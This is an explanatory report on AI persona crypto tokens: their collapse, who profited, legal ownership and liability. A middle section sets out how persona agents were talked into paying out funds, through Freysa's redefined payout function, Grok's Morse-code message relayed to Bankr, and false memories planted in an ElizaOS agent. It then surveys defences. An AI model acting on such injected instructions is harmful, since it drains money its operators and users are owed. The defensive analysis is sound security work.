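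### Testing the explanations

A general fall in crypto prices can't have started the collapse, although it must have made recovery harder afterward. In the week to 13 January 2025, ai16z fell from $2.26 to $1.10 and VIRTUAL lost 48%, while bitcoin stayed at around $95,000. The whole crypto market didn't reach its first-quarter high until about five days later.

The largest agent tokens had already halved by the time Trump's memecoin started trading around 18 January. People who attribute the collapse to money moving to other memecoins usually mean this coin. It may well have drawn away some buyers who would otherwise have bought agent tokens at the lower prices, but this can only have mattered for a while. If traders had simply switched from agent tokens to other memecoins, those memecoins should have gained. Instead, memecoins as a whole shrank from $150.6 billion in December 2024 to $47.2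 billion in November 2025, and trading in them fell 93% between January and March.

Competition from better AI products has a similar timing problem as an explanation for the collapse. DeepSeek released R1, the cheap Chinese model that sent AI stocks down, on 20 January. CoinGecko's *2025 Q1 Crypto Industry Report* (2025) shows that four of the largest AI infrastructure tokens also lost between 46% and 50% that quarter, so investors weren't just leaving personas for more serious AI projects.

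Competition is more convincing as a reason why the tokens never recovered. A trader can now ask an ordinary AI assistant to summarize crypto news, which was much of what aixbt did. Most AI tokens lost value between April 2025 and September 2026, but the token of Venice, which sells access to AI models, rose more than twelvefold. That is only one token, but it suggests that some buyers still wanted AI tokens with a product behind them.

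Fading novelty fits the January timing better. GOAT had lost more than 60% of its peak value by mid-December 2024, while the whole sector was still growing. CoinGecko wrote in its report on the year that the story of AI influencers on X, which Truth Terminal had started, "has largely fallen off". Traders had moved on to platforms and frameworks, and by January those were no longer new either. Haseeb Qureshi of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly said at the time that the agents were really chatbots with memecoins attached. Observers quoted by DL News also thought early enthusiasm for social and meme-based projects had been excessive.

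CryptoPotato's *Meme Coins Dominate 2025 Again, But AI Agents Are Closing In Fast* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports, from CoinGecko data, that investors' interest in AI agents grew strongly in 2025. But CoinGecko measures interest by visits to its pages, and people also visit to watch their holdings fall or to look up newer projects. People could also easily have become more interested in agents while losing interest in personas that post jokes.

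The agents' low income explains why prices had so far to fall, but not why they crashed in January, since the agents had earned little in November too. A company's shares usually stop falling when its profits or assets make them look cheap, but a token without either has no such level. Yu and colleagues compared ten agents' peak market capitalization with the most their wallets ever held. The ratio was above 10 for eight of the ten, and about 10,000 for one called Axelrod. Large crypto lending and trading services have ratios below 1 on a similar measure.

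The agents were also less capable than their marketing suggested. More than 17,000 had launched on Virtuals by September 2025, but the platform's team told Yu and colleagues there were "not a ton that are advanced execution level". Most just connected a language model to a few outside services. Of the ten investment projects in the paper's wider survey, only three traded with pooled money.

In the most likely sequence of events, the novelty wore off first. Nearly everyone holding the tokens hoped to sell them to newer buyers, and falling prices removed that hope. On Virtuals, the falling prices also lowered the prices of every other agent's token. The weak crypto market and better AI products came later and helped prevent a recovery.

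### Who made money?

Yu and colleagues, who all work for crypto companies, carried out the most detailed study of profits. They followed 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of 11 projects on Solana, with results up to February 2026. They counted each increase in a wallet's balance as a purchase at that day's price and each decrease as a sale. They matched each sale to the wallet's oldest tokens and valued unsold tokens at the latest price.

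| Project | Wallets | Median result | In profit | At a loss | All wallets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$3.93 | 26.1% | 66.6% | About −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | −$0.01 | 35.8% | 53.8% | +$24.1 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | −$0.19 | 23.7% | 65.8% | +$8.4 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$29.69 | 6.2% | 78.1% | About −$166 million |

Across all 11 projects, 62% of wallets lost money. The top 1% of profitable wallets, 2,590 in all, made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. One ai16z wallet made $158.2 million. Yu and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with insiders getting in early, but they did not identify the wallets' owners. Some winners may have been outsiders who got lucky, and some people surely had several wallets.

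The paper's best-known result, that holders lost $191.7 million, deserves more caution. About 87% of that loss comes from Aiccelerate DAO, which had only 1% of the wallets, and a single wallet there accounts for $56.7 million. The method can't distinguish purchases from gifts or transfers, so someone who received tokens for free, or cheaply in a private sale, appears to have paid the full market price and lost it. An exchange's shared wallet can also appear to be a single holder with an enormous loss. The share of wallets that lost money is less sensitive to a few huge wallets, although free tokens distort it too.

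The same problem affects the study's $34.3 million profit figure for the projects' own funds. The study reports a large gain for the ai16z fund, for example, but the fund's wallet held only $139,000 in November 2025. Most of the gain had either left the wallet by then or existed only because the method counts transfers as trades.

### How many agents are still active?

*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) tracked 275 AI tokens from 6 April 2025 to 1 September 2026. Of these, 195 (71%) still traded at the end. The group's total value fell by 36%, almost entirely because surviving tokens fell in price. The group is much broader than persona tokens, since it includes the tokens of large blockchains such as NEAR, and the study period began after the crash.

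Most projects that survived still lost most of their value. In a smaller set of projects that Shen and colleagues followed, the median survivor kept 22% of its April 2025 value. The median was 9% for agents for trading and other financial services and 20% for projects that create content, though both groups were small.

A token can also keep trading after everyone has stopped working on the project, so Shen and colleagues examined 364 projects that had both a token and a public code repository. They counted a token as alive if it was worth over $1 million, and the code as alive if someone had updated it in the previous 180 days. Both were alive in 120 projects and neither in 87. Only the code was alive in 107, and only the token in 50.

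The figure is far lower in a public register of AI agents on several blockchains, which opened in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) classifies 49.5% of the register's entries as empty, 47% as template copies that hardly anyone touched after registering them, and only 0.9% as genuine, active agents. Many people registered agents in bulk, so this last percentage reflects how easy it is to register as well as how often agents fail. Most of the genuine agents were on Base, the blockchain where Virtuals began.

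## How have persona agents that hold money been fooled or robbed?

If software can sign a persona's payments without human approval, a stranger may be able to get paid just by writing to the persona, as happened in several of the best-known cases. In others, thieves broke into an operator's control panel or impersonated the human behind the persona.

Persona agents can be fooled because strangers' messages reach the model in the same prompt as the operator's instructions. Software can label those messages as untrusted, but the model may still treat a stranger's request as an order, which security researchers call prompt injection. An account that can only post may end up promoting a silly coin, as Truth Terminal did with RUSSELL, but one with a wallet can lose its money, and no bank can reverse a blockchain payment.

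### Talking the model into paying

Freysa is an AI persona whose developers ran a prompt injection contest. On 22 November 2024 they gave it control of a pot of cryptocurrency and told it never to transfer the money. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever persuaded it to release the pot would keep the money. According to Bitcoinist, early messages cost around $10, and the price rose with each attempt toward a cap of $4,500. The pot received 70% of each fee, and the developers kept the rest.

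A user called p0pular.eth won a $47,316 prize pot from an AI model after 482 attempts by 195 players, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. The player convinced the model that its function for paying out the prize also approved incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. The model called the function to accept the donation, which paid out the whole pot. Its rule against paying out didn't stop it because the player's message had changed what the function appeared to do.

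The programmer Simon Willison points out in *0xfreysa/agent* that players could inspect Freysa's instructions and source code, so its makers weren't relying on secrecy. The last message cost about $449, so it was worth sending for anyone who thought it had a 1% chance of working. The model had refused 99.8% of attempts, but that isn't good enough for an unattended wallet, because at that rate an account that received 500 such messages would have about a 65% chance of paying somebody. Most messages on X are not serious attacks, but attackers there can usually try for free.

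In February 2026 a persona called Lobstar Wilde sent all of its LOBSTAR, a memecoin, to a user who had asked for 4 SOL, which was worth far less. The persona's creator, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, had given it an X account, $50,000 in SOL and the goal of turning the money into $1 million, according to the crypto news site ForkLog. Strangers had then created LOBSTAR and given the persona 5% of the supply. The user said the 4 SOL would pay to treat an uncle who had caught tetanus from a lobster.

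ForkLog valued the gift at about $250,000, while The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) valued it at $441,000. Both are paper values. The sad story prompted the gift, but The Bitcoin Street Journal attributes its size to a crash that erased the agent's record of its balance and left its wallet working. The model then treated the whole holding as coins it had just bought.

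The loss from Grok's wallet in May 2026 involved two AI systems, Grok and Bankr. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on X. Bankr carries out crypto transactions that people request in posts. It automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it, including Grok's, which nobody at xAI managed. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first gave this wallet a membership token that unlocked its full transfer functions.

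The attacker then sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok's response led Bankr to transfer three billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000 according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* attributes the weakness to Bankr treating Grok's text as an order from the wallet's owner.

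An earlier version of Bankr had ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but its developers dropped the safeguard when they rewrote the software. About 80% of the money was returned. A group representing DRB holders said the attacker offered to return it only after they had identified him.

### Breaking into the controls

On 18 March 2025, somebody got into the operator's dashboard for aixbt, a persona that comments on crypto markets, and entered prompts that made it send away about 55 ETH, or roughly $100,000, according to the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025). The team called the wallet a simulation wallet, but the ETH in it was real. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the team paused the dashboard and moved its keys.

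Teaching the model to distrust strangers probably would not have prevented this theft, because the attacker sent the prompts through a channel meant for its operator. A payment limit might have reduced the loss, but only if the attacker couldn't raise the limit from the same dashboard.

### Impersonating Ayrey

On 29 October 2024, a hijacker took over Ayrey's personal X account without needing to fool a model. Thuo (2024), in *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token*, attributes the takeover to a SIM swap, in which an attacker gets a mobile carrier to move the victim's phone number to another SIM card. The attacker then receives the victim's text messages, including any codes for resetting passwords.

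The hijacker used the account to promote a coin called Infinite Backrooms (IB). GOAT had made early buyers rich less than three weeks before, so a coin that looked like an official release from Ayrey was easy to sell. IB's market capitalization reached $25 million before its price fell 98%. The wallet that created the coin had bought 124.6 million IB for $38,400 and sold them within 45 minutes for about $600,000, according to CoinGape's *Truth Terminal Creators X Hacked*. Truth Terminal's account warned followers that the links were scams. The people who lost money had bought IB with their own wallets, so limits on the persona's wallet could not have protected them.

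On 27 November, ZachXBT, an independent investigator who traces crypto thefts, published findings that connect the hijack to takeovers of accounts belonging to McDonald's, the singer Usher and others (*ZachXBT's latest investigation*, translated by ChainCatcher). The nine takeovers brought in about $3.5 million. He accused a former professional Fortnite player of organizing them and, as The Defiant reports, of gambling the money away. These are one investigator's allegations, not a court's findings. If he is right, the thief had little special interest in AI, since the same method worked on McDonald's account.

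### Planting false memories

A stranger can also change how an agent later acts for another user. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on an ElizaOS agent connected to X and an Ethereum wallet. At first, the agent sent them a small amount of real money when they simply asked for it in a reply. They blocked that attack by marking outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

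The researchers then attacked the agent's memory. On Discord, they sent it a message containing an invented record of earlier exchanges, followed by a harmless question. The agent answered only the question, but the software saved the whole message. When a transfer request later arrived on X, the software retrieved the false record from the memory it used for both sites, and the agent sent the money to the researchers' address. A user requesting a transfer would have had no reason to suspect anything, because the attack took place on another site.

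The researchers built 135 simulated multi-step crypto tasks and 564 attacks on them, then tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Attacks almost never succeeded against Sonnet 3.7 when the malicious instructions were in outside data. When the instructions were in memory, 55.1% of attacks succeeded even against the most advanced reasoning model. These tests started with the false memory already in place, so the 55.1% figure doesn't account for whether an attacker could plant one.

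Warnings in the prompt worked fairly well against instructions in outside data but poorly against false memories. Even telling the model to ask for confirmation before paying often failed, and a false memory can claim that the user has already confirmed. Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on about 5,200 examples, some with false memories and some without. Successful attacks fell from 103 out of 121 (85.1%) to two (1.7%), and the model did ordinary tasks as well as before. But the test used only single-step tasks and the same general kind of attack as the training data, so a new kind might well have succeeded more often.

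The models in that study are old now. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model operate a test wallet, with malicious instructions hidden in six of the ten tasks. Both ignored a forged invoice and a fake exchange, but both proposed paying into a fake bridge, a service meant to move assets between blockchains. The models knew they were working in a research testbed, which may have made them more careful. Memory attacks also still work. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory.

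### What safeguards cost in autonomy

**Spending limits** take away the least autonomy. Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, released in February 2026, let users cap what an agent spends per session and per transaction. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* quotes the company's complaint that agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point". In ForkLog, its developers give the example of an agent that finds an opportunity at three in the morning and moves the money while its owner sleeps. A successful attacker can still take everything up to the session cap, and perhaps the same amount again in the next session.

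A spending cap also blocks payments that the owner might have wanted. *APEX* (2026) tested budgets for agents that pay for online services. The budgets cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the software refused those that would have exceeded a limit.

**Lists of approved recipients** can block a payment to a thief whatever the model writes. They would probably have prevented the transfers from Lobstar Wilde and from Grok's wallet. But a persona limited to such a list can't tip a stranger for a good joke or hire someone new until its operator adds them. Patlan and colleagues warn that an attacker may also get access to the list.

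**Human approval** takes away the most independence. A persona that needs it for every payment is back in Truth Terminal's position. Patlan and colleagues consider it a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. As a compromise, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends requiring approval only for payments above a certain amount. The request should reach the operator through a separate channel, so that a manipulated model can't approve it itself. Text messages would be a poor choice, since Ayrey's hijacker apparently took over his phone number.

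**Separating the model from the signing software** makes the other limits harder to evade. *AESP* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can only submit a request, and separate code checks it against the owner's rules before signing. The guarantee is void if the agent can call the signing functions directly. Otherwise, the agent can act freely within the rules but can't make an exception, even for a good reason.

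Separating a persona from the system that holds its keys isn't enough to prevent theft. Grok and Bankr were already separate, and Grok never held a key, but Bankr mistakenly accepted Grok's words as sufficient authority. After the theft, Bankr restored its block on Grok and added optional controls, including a switch that stops replies on X from triggering any action. The switch makes a persona much safer, but the persona can no longer pay people by replying to them, which was much of the appeal of having a wallet on X.

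Ghosh compared several automatic checks on 140 harmful and 120 legitimate scenarios. The AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, judged only 120 of these.

| Check before signing | Harmful scenarios stopped | Legitimate scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Simulation of the transaction, checked against rules | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| AI reviewer | 58.3% | 85% |
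| Ghosh's method | 93.6% | 97.5% |

Simulation failed mostly because it shows only what a transaction would do at the moment of the check. An attacker can change a contract or move a price before the transaction goes through, and all 50 attacks of this kind got past the simulation. In one of them, the AI reviewer approved two cases out of five without seeing the simulation and all five after seeing it, because the contract still looked clean.

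Ghosh's method attaches conditions to the transaction itself. If the simulation shows the wallet receiving 100 tokens, the blockchain cancels the real transaction unless at least 99 arrive. The nine attacks that this method missed drained the wallet through many small trades, each losing about 1.8%, which the rules allowed. A $5,000 session budget kept the loss from each of those attacks below $4,800. In longer sessions of ordinary use, the same budget blocked nine of 200 legitimate transactions. Ghosh designed both the method and the attacks, so the percentages are better evidence of which attacks each check can handle than of how often it would work on real thieves.

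Another option is to compensate users for losses, which doesn't require restricting the agent. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent's provider lock up a deposit and promise, for example, that the agent will never pay more than a set amount. If a user reports a broken promise and an independent verifier confirms it from the agent's records, the user is paid from the deposit. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained them, and in 79.8% when the software recorded permissions and actions more explicitly. The scheme needs a provider willing to put up the money, and the fixed payout may be smaller than the loss.

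## Who owns a persona's assets, and who answers for what it says and sells?

An AI persona can't own anything under present law. Only humans and organizations that the law treats as persons, such as companies, can own property, and no country gives an AI system that status. Every coin in a persona's wallet therefore belongs to some human or organization. If a persona's post or payment harms someone, the victim has to find a human or an organization to sue.

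### What the Truth Collective holds

A stranger who sent coins to Truth Terminal in October 2024 probably made a gift to Ayrey, whatever the stranger intended. IQ.wiki's page on Truth Terminal reports that existing law treated the persona's holdings as his personal property. A wiki is weak authority for a legal claim, but the reasoning is straightforward, because Ayrey held the keys and no other legal person was involved. His tax bill might therefore have depended on the price of Fartcoin, and his creditors could have claimed the persona's holdings if he had gone bankrupt.

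According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey said in October 2024 that he would move the wallet to "a legal entity (trust or similar)" and leave its holdings alone until a transparent governance process was in place. In January 2025 he announced a foundation to hold the wallets and the intellectual property, which ChainCatcher describes as a short-term solution on the way to making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. Outsiders could not see how the financial committee had decided on that month's Fartcoin sale, so the process was less transparent than he had promised.

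The Truth Collective is probably this foundation under a later name. According to *AI bot becomes crypto millionaire and demands to be recognized as human*, Ayrey registered it in 2025 as a non-profit to manage the bot's digital assets. The country of registration is unclear, and the evidence that he registered it at all seems to come from Ayrey himself. The country determines what legal form the body can take, who supervises it and whether it may exist to benefit a chatbot. The word "foundation" doesn't settle these questions, since many countries let almost any non-profit use it.

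The intellectual property may be worth less than it sounds. Under Meta's license for Llama 3, people who modify the model own their modifications, but Meta still owns the original. The Truth Collective can own what Ayrey's training added, but it depends on Meta's permission to use the rest.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The more firmly Ayrey insists that the model writes every word, the weaker his US copyright in Truth Terminal's posts becomes. But in New Zealand, his home country, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the necessary arrangements for its creation.

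### A company, a trust or a foundation?

| Holder | Who owns the assets | Who decides | Main weakness for a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The company, which belongs to its shareholders | Directors, whom the shareholders can replace | Shareholders can change its purpose or sell the persona |
| Trust | The trustees, for the benefit of others | The trustees, within the terms of the trust | An AI can't be a beneficiary who takes the trustees to court |
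| Foundation | The foundation, which has no owners | A board or council, under a charter | Often nobody has a strong reason to enforce the charter |

A company is cheap and familiar, and it would protect Ayrey's own savings from many claims against the persona. But somebody has to own its shares, and that person could close the persona down as soon as it stopped being profitable.

A trust seems closer to the arrangement people imagine when they compare Truth Terminal to a child star. But a language model can't sue a dishonest trustee, as a child eventually could. Trusts for pets, which most US states allow, partly address this problem by letting a person enforce the trust on the animal's behalf. Many countries are reluctant to allow trusts for other non-charitable purposes, though, and it would be hard to argue that keeping Truth Terminal online is charitable.

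A foundation is the best owner for a persona's assets because it can hold property indefinitely without belonging to anyone. Its charter could require the board to pay for the model's computing, keep a copy of its weights and consult the model before large sales, but the board would still interpret the model's answers. If the board members are Ayrey's friends and no outsider has the right to challenge them, they decide how independent the persona is.

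### What could "owning itself" mean?

According to the 2025 article on the Truth Collective, Ayrey says he wants official recognition that an AI can own property and pay taxes. A weaker version is possible today. A foundation could own the weights and the wallet, and its charter could require the board to carry out the model's requests wherever the law allows. The model would have some influence over the organization that owns it, though the board could overrule the model or stop running it.

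The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a bolder approach using American company law. A person sets up a limited liability company and writes into its operating agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides. The person then transfers assets to the company and resigns as its only member. This leaves a legal person, the company, with no human in charge. Critics doubt that this would survive in court. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, and a judge could easily conclude that legislators never meant to allow this.

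Even if it worked, somebody would have to rent the servers and write the prompt, and that person would have a good deal of influence over the "owner's" decisions.

### The argument over legal personhood

The best case for making AI systems legal persons is practical and doesn't depend on whether they are conscious. Companies aren't conscious, and the law made them persons because it was useful to be able to name, tax and sue a pool of assets. Suppose a persona with $40 million libels someone. If it were a legal person, the victim could sue it and collect from its wallet, even if its operator were broke, anonymous or dead. The operator's own creditors could not take the money first.

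Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein add a safety argument for such rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). A capable AI with the right to own property and enforce contracts can gain from trading with people, and it would risk losing those gains by fighting them. Without those rights, it might reasonably expect people to take whatever it has or switch it off. But this argument is about systems that pursue goals over long periods, and there is little sign that Truth Terminal does.

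The argument against AI personhood is that a foundation or a company already provides nearly all the practical benefits. It can be sued, taxed and insured, and it has human directors who can go to prison. Personhood for the AI itself would mainly remove those humans. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people would use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. An operator could give risky work to an AI person with no assets, leaving victims unable to collect damages.

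Anyone with the weights can also copy a persona, and it is hard to say which copy would own the wallet, or whether both would owe its debts. The model's consent is also easy to obtain. Truth Terminal repeatedly offered Ayrey all of its memecoin money, and an operator who can regenerate an answer twenty times can get agreement to almost anything. Such a legal person would need a human guardian, so the arrangement would again resemble the foundation.

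The case against legal personhood is stronger for systems of this kind, and lawmakers have mostly agreed. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the EU never adopted the idea. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood.

### Who answers for a harmful post?

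The operator usually owns a persona's assets and answers for what it says and sells. Crypto marketing calls these systems agents, but in law an agent is a person who acts for another. The standard American summary of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A British Columbia tribunal applied the same idea in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay.

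An operator who approves posts is even more clearly responsible for them. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), a securities fraud case, the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is the person with ultimate authority over its content and whether to publish it. The court compared this to a speech, which belongs to the speaker even if a speechwriter wrote it. On that reasoning, Ayrey made Truth Terminal's statements by releasing them, even though Llama composed them.

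Whether the operator has to pay depends on the kind of harm. Someone libeled by a persona has a fairly ordinary claim against the person who published the post. A trader who lost money on a memecoin has a much weaker one. Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care and a resulting loss, and courts seldom find a duty to protect strangers from purely financial losses. The people who bought RUSSELL at its peak would probably fail to establish that duty. A fraud claim avoids that obstacle, but they would need to show that someone knowingly or recklessly made a false statement to get people to rely on it. Truth Terminal had asked what species Russell was, and a question like that is not a false statement.

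The framework's developers are further removed from liability. Open-source licenses normally disclaim it, and although a license can't bind a stranger who never accepted it, courts are also wary of blaming toolmakers for what users do. In *Risley v. Uniswap Labs*, buyers of scam tokens sued the company behind the exchange software they had used to trade. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2023, comparing it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because someone used the car to rob a bank. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal claims in 2025. The analogy would help developers less if their framework's default settings caused the harm, for example by publishing replies that no human had read.

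The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, but they exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not ordinary investment losses.

A lawsuit against the model's developer is usually the least likely to succeed. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company warned users that the model makes mistakes and partly because the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. Meta would have an additional defense in a case over Truth Terminal, because Ayrey retrained Meta's model on material the company had never seen.

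### Who answers for a payment?

A persona's transfer binds its operator in many cases, because US law recognizes contracts that software forms even when no human knew about them. But Lobstar Wilde's payment to the man with the sick uncle was a gift rather than a contract. If the man invented the illness, the wallet's owner could sue him for fraud. If the story was true, the owner could still argue that the payment was a mistake, since the man had asked for 4 SOL. Either claim would be awkward because the joke was public.

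The theft from Grok's wallet makes a stronger negligence case against a software company. Bankr's developers had dropped their own safeguard against it, so they could hardly say that nobody had foreseen the danger. Identifying a plaintiff would be harder, because nobody at xAI had managed the wallet. In both this theft and the hijack of Ayrey's account, the attacker is the obvious person to blame, but victims can't sue him unless they can find him.

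### Was GOAT a security?

The answer determines whether US securities law protects buyers by requiring sellers to disclose a great deal and letting buyers sue sellers who don't. The relevant test comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about W. J. Howey, a Florida company that sold strips of an orange grove along with contracts to tend the trees. In economic terms, buyers were investing in the company's orange business, though they thought they were purchasing land.

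Under the *Howey* test, a deal is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if a person (1) invests money (2) in a common enterprise (3) with a reasonable expectation of profits (4) from the efforts of others. GOAT meets only some of these conditions.

**Investment of money.** Anyone who bought GOAT with SOL meets this condition. Truth Terminal and Ayrey received theirs as gifts, so they probably don't.

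GOAT probably does not meet the **common enterprise** requirement. Courts often look for money that investors have pooled to fund a business, but nobody could spend the SOL in GOAT's liquidity pool on development. It was there to pay the next person who sold GOAT.

**Expectation of profits.** Most buyers plainly hoped to make money, but that alone isn't enough, because people buy baseball cards with the same hope.

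**Efforts of others.** The coin's anonymous creator promised nothing, so a buyer's lawyer would point to Ayrey, who kept the model running, and to the persona, whose posts kept people interested. Buyers were surely counting on both. But Ayrey denied creating the coin, and neither he nor the persona sold it to the public or promised to run a business for its holders.

In February 2025, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reached the same result for memecoins in general. Their *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* compared these coins to collectibles whose value comes from speculation and market sentiment. A promoter who mainly hypes a coin on social media and gets exchanges to list it is probably not making the kind of effort *Howey* requires. The staff excluded products labeled memecoins merely to evade the law, and noted that other agencies could still prosecute fraud.

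Under this approach, federal securities law won't protect buyers if their memecoins fail, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Implications of the SEC's Stance that Meme Coins are not Securities* (2025). Kimpel's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Meme Coins* notes that Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw publicly disagreed with the statement. She objected that people issue memecoins, like any other financial product, to make money.

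A staff statement has no legal force, but in March 2026 the SEC itself addressed the question in a joint release with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The release replaced the staff's earlier views. It classifies memecoins as "digital collectibles", like digital art and video game items, and gives the example of WIF, a coin based on a picture of a dog in a knitted hat. It also clarifies two points that matter for GOAT. A common enterprise is always necessary, and promises by third parties don't count unless the issuer authorized them or colluded with the people making them.

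The only remaining realistic way for GOAT to be a security is if someone proved that Ayrey and the coin's creator had planned the launch together. Ayrey's promises and the persona's could then count as the issuer's. Even then, the SEC thinks promises without milestones or funding are unlikely to create reasonable expectations of profit, and the persona's proposed film about the Goatse Singularity had no budget or schedule.

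### A token sold to pay for an agent

Suppose a team sells $2 million worth of tokens to build an AI persona that trades crypto. On its website, the team names the engineers, promises a working version by June and explains that the agent will use its profits to buy back tokens, which should raise their price. This sale almost certainly meets all four conditions, because buyers invest money, the team pools it to fund one project, they expect to profit, and the profit depends on the team's work.

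The token might still not be a security by itself. In the SEC's view, the security is the deal that combines the token with the team's promises, much as the oranges in *Howey* were not securities on their own. By contrast, a token that gives its owner a share of a business's profits or assets is itself a security in digital form. The original ai16z came close to this, since holders were supposed to be able to redeem their tokens for the fund's assets if it succeeded.

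A seller might argue that the profits come from software, not from anyone's efforts. The SEC treats coins such as bitcoin as commodities partly because their value comes from a system that runs without a central party. An agent doesn't resemble such a system if its makers choose the model, pay for the servers and fix the bugs. The argument would be stronger for an agent that could run without its makers, but courts have yet to settle how *Howey* applies to that kind of agent.

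A persona account's model may also make promises on the team's behalf, a risk that ordinary companies don't have. Buyers may rely on promises an issuer makes through its official social media accounts. If the persona's account is one of these, a detailed schedule the model posts for a new product may count as such a promise. Under the SEC's interpretation, the post can affect later sales but can't turn earlier ones into securities sales.

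A project can also leave this category, and its token can trade free of securities law, once the team has kept its promises or has announced widely and unambiguously that it is giving up. The team remains liable for anything false it said before. Shaw Walters's announcement in August 2026 that his project's token was "dead" may be an example. If the sale of ai16z involved an investment contract, that announcement probably ended it, without excusing any earlier misconduct.

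The rules may change again, since the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets on 18 August 2026. According to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026), new projects could raise $5 million over four years without full registration, and a larger exemption would allow up to $75 million a year. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026) explains that a team that had finished or permanently stopped its promised work could file a form certifying this, though the SEC could challenge it. States would lose much of their power to require registration but could still pursue fraud. The team in the example above would need such an exemption, but GOAT's creator would not.

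The SEC's proposed Regulation Crypto Assets leaves the definition of an investment contract to *Howey*, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed SEC Regulation Crypto Assets*, and none of it was in effect when the SEC published it. Congress has not settled the matter either. On 15 September, a motion to take up the CLARITY Act, a bill to set rules for the whole crypto market, failed 49 to 50 in the Senate, which Nam (2026) calls a stinging defeat in *This bill could reshape crypto in America*. The bill was still awaiting further action in October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

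### The European approach

The EU largely avoids the question that dominates American crypto law, which is whether a token is a security. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) covers most crypto tokens that aren't already financial instruments, including memecoins. Anyone who offers such a token to the public must generally be a legal entity and publish a white paper describing the project and its risks. Retail buyers who purchase directly from the offeror normally have 14 days to withdraw. Small offers, such as those under €1 million in a year, are exempt from the white paper rule.

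The team selling $2 million of tokens would therefore need a white paper in Europe whether or not *Howey* applied. GOAT fits MiCA less easily because the rules for issuers assume an identifiable issuer, and GOAT's is anonymous. Responsibility for the white paper instead falls on trading platforms that list a token on their own initiative. European buyers of a coin like GOAT get more information than American ones, but have no one to pay them back if it loses its value. MiCA's main provisions also began to apply only on 30 December 2024, after GOAT's peak.

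### Paid promotion and manipulation

Americans who accept money from an issuer to promote a security must disclose the payment and its size. Kim Kardashian agreed in 2022 to pay $1.26 million for failing to disclose the $250,000 she received for an Instagram post about a crypto token. The disclosure rule would apply to a persona that promoted the trading agent's token for a fee, but probably not to one that promoted GOAT.

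Consumer law is broader. The US Federal Trade Commission expects anyone who endorses a product to disclose connections that could affect their credibility, and in 2023 it revised its guides to cover virtual influencers. A gift of coins from a token's creator would probably count as such a connection. It is less clear whether a gift from an unrelated holder would, although the motive is often the same. The UK goes further. Businesses there can generally promote crypto tokens, including memecoins, only if an authorized firm makes or approves the promotion, and breaking that rule can be a crime.

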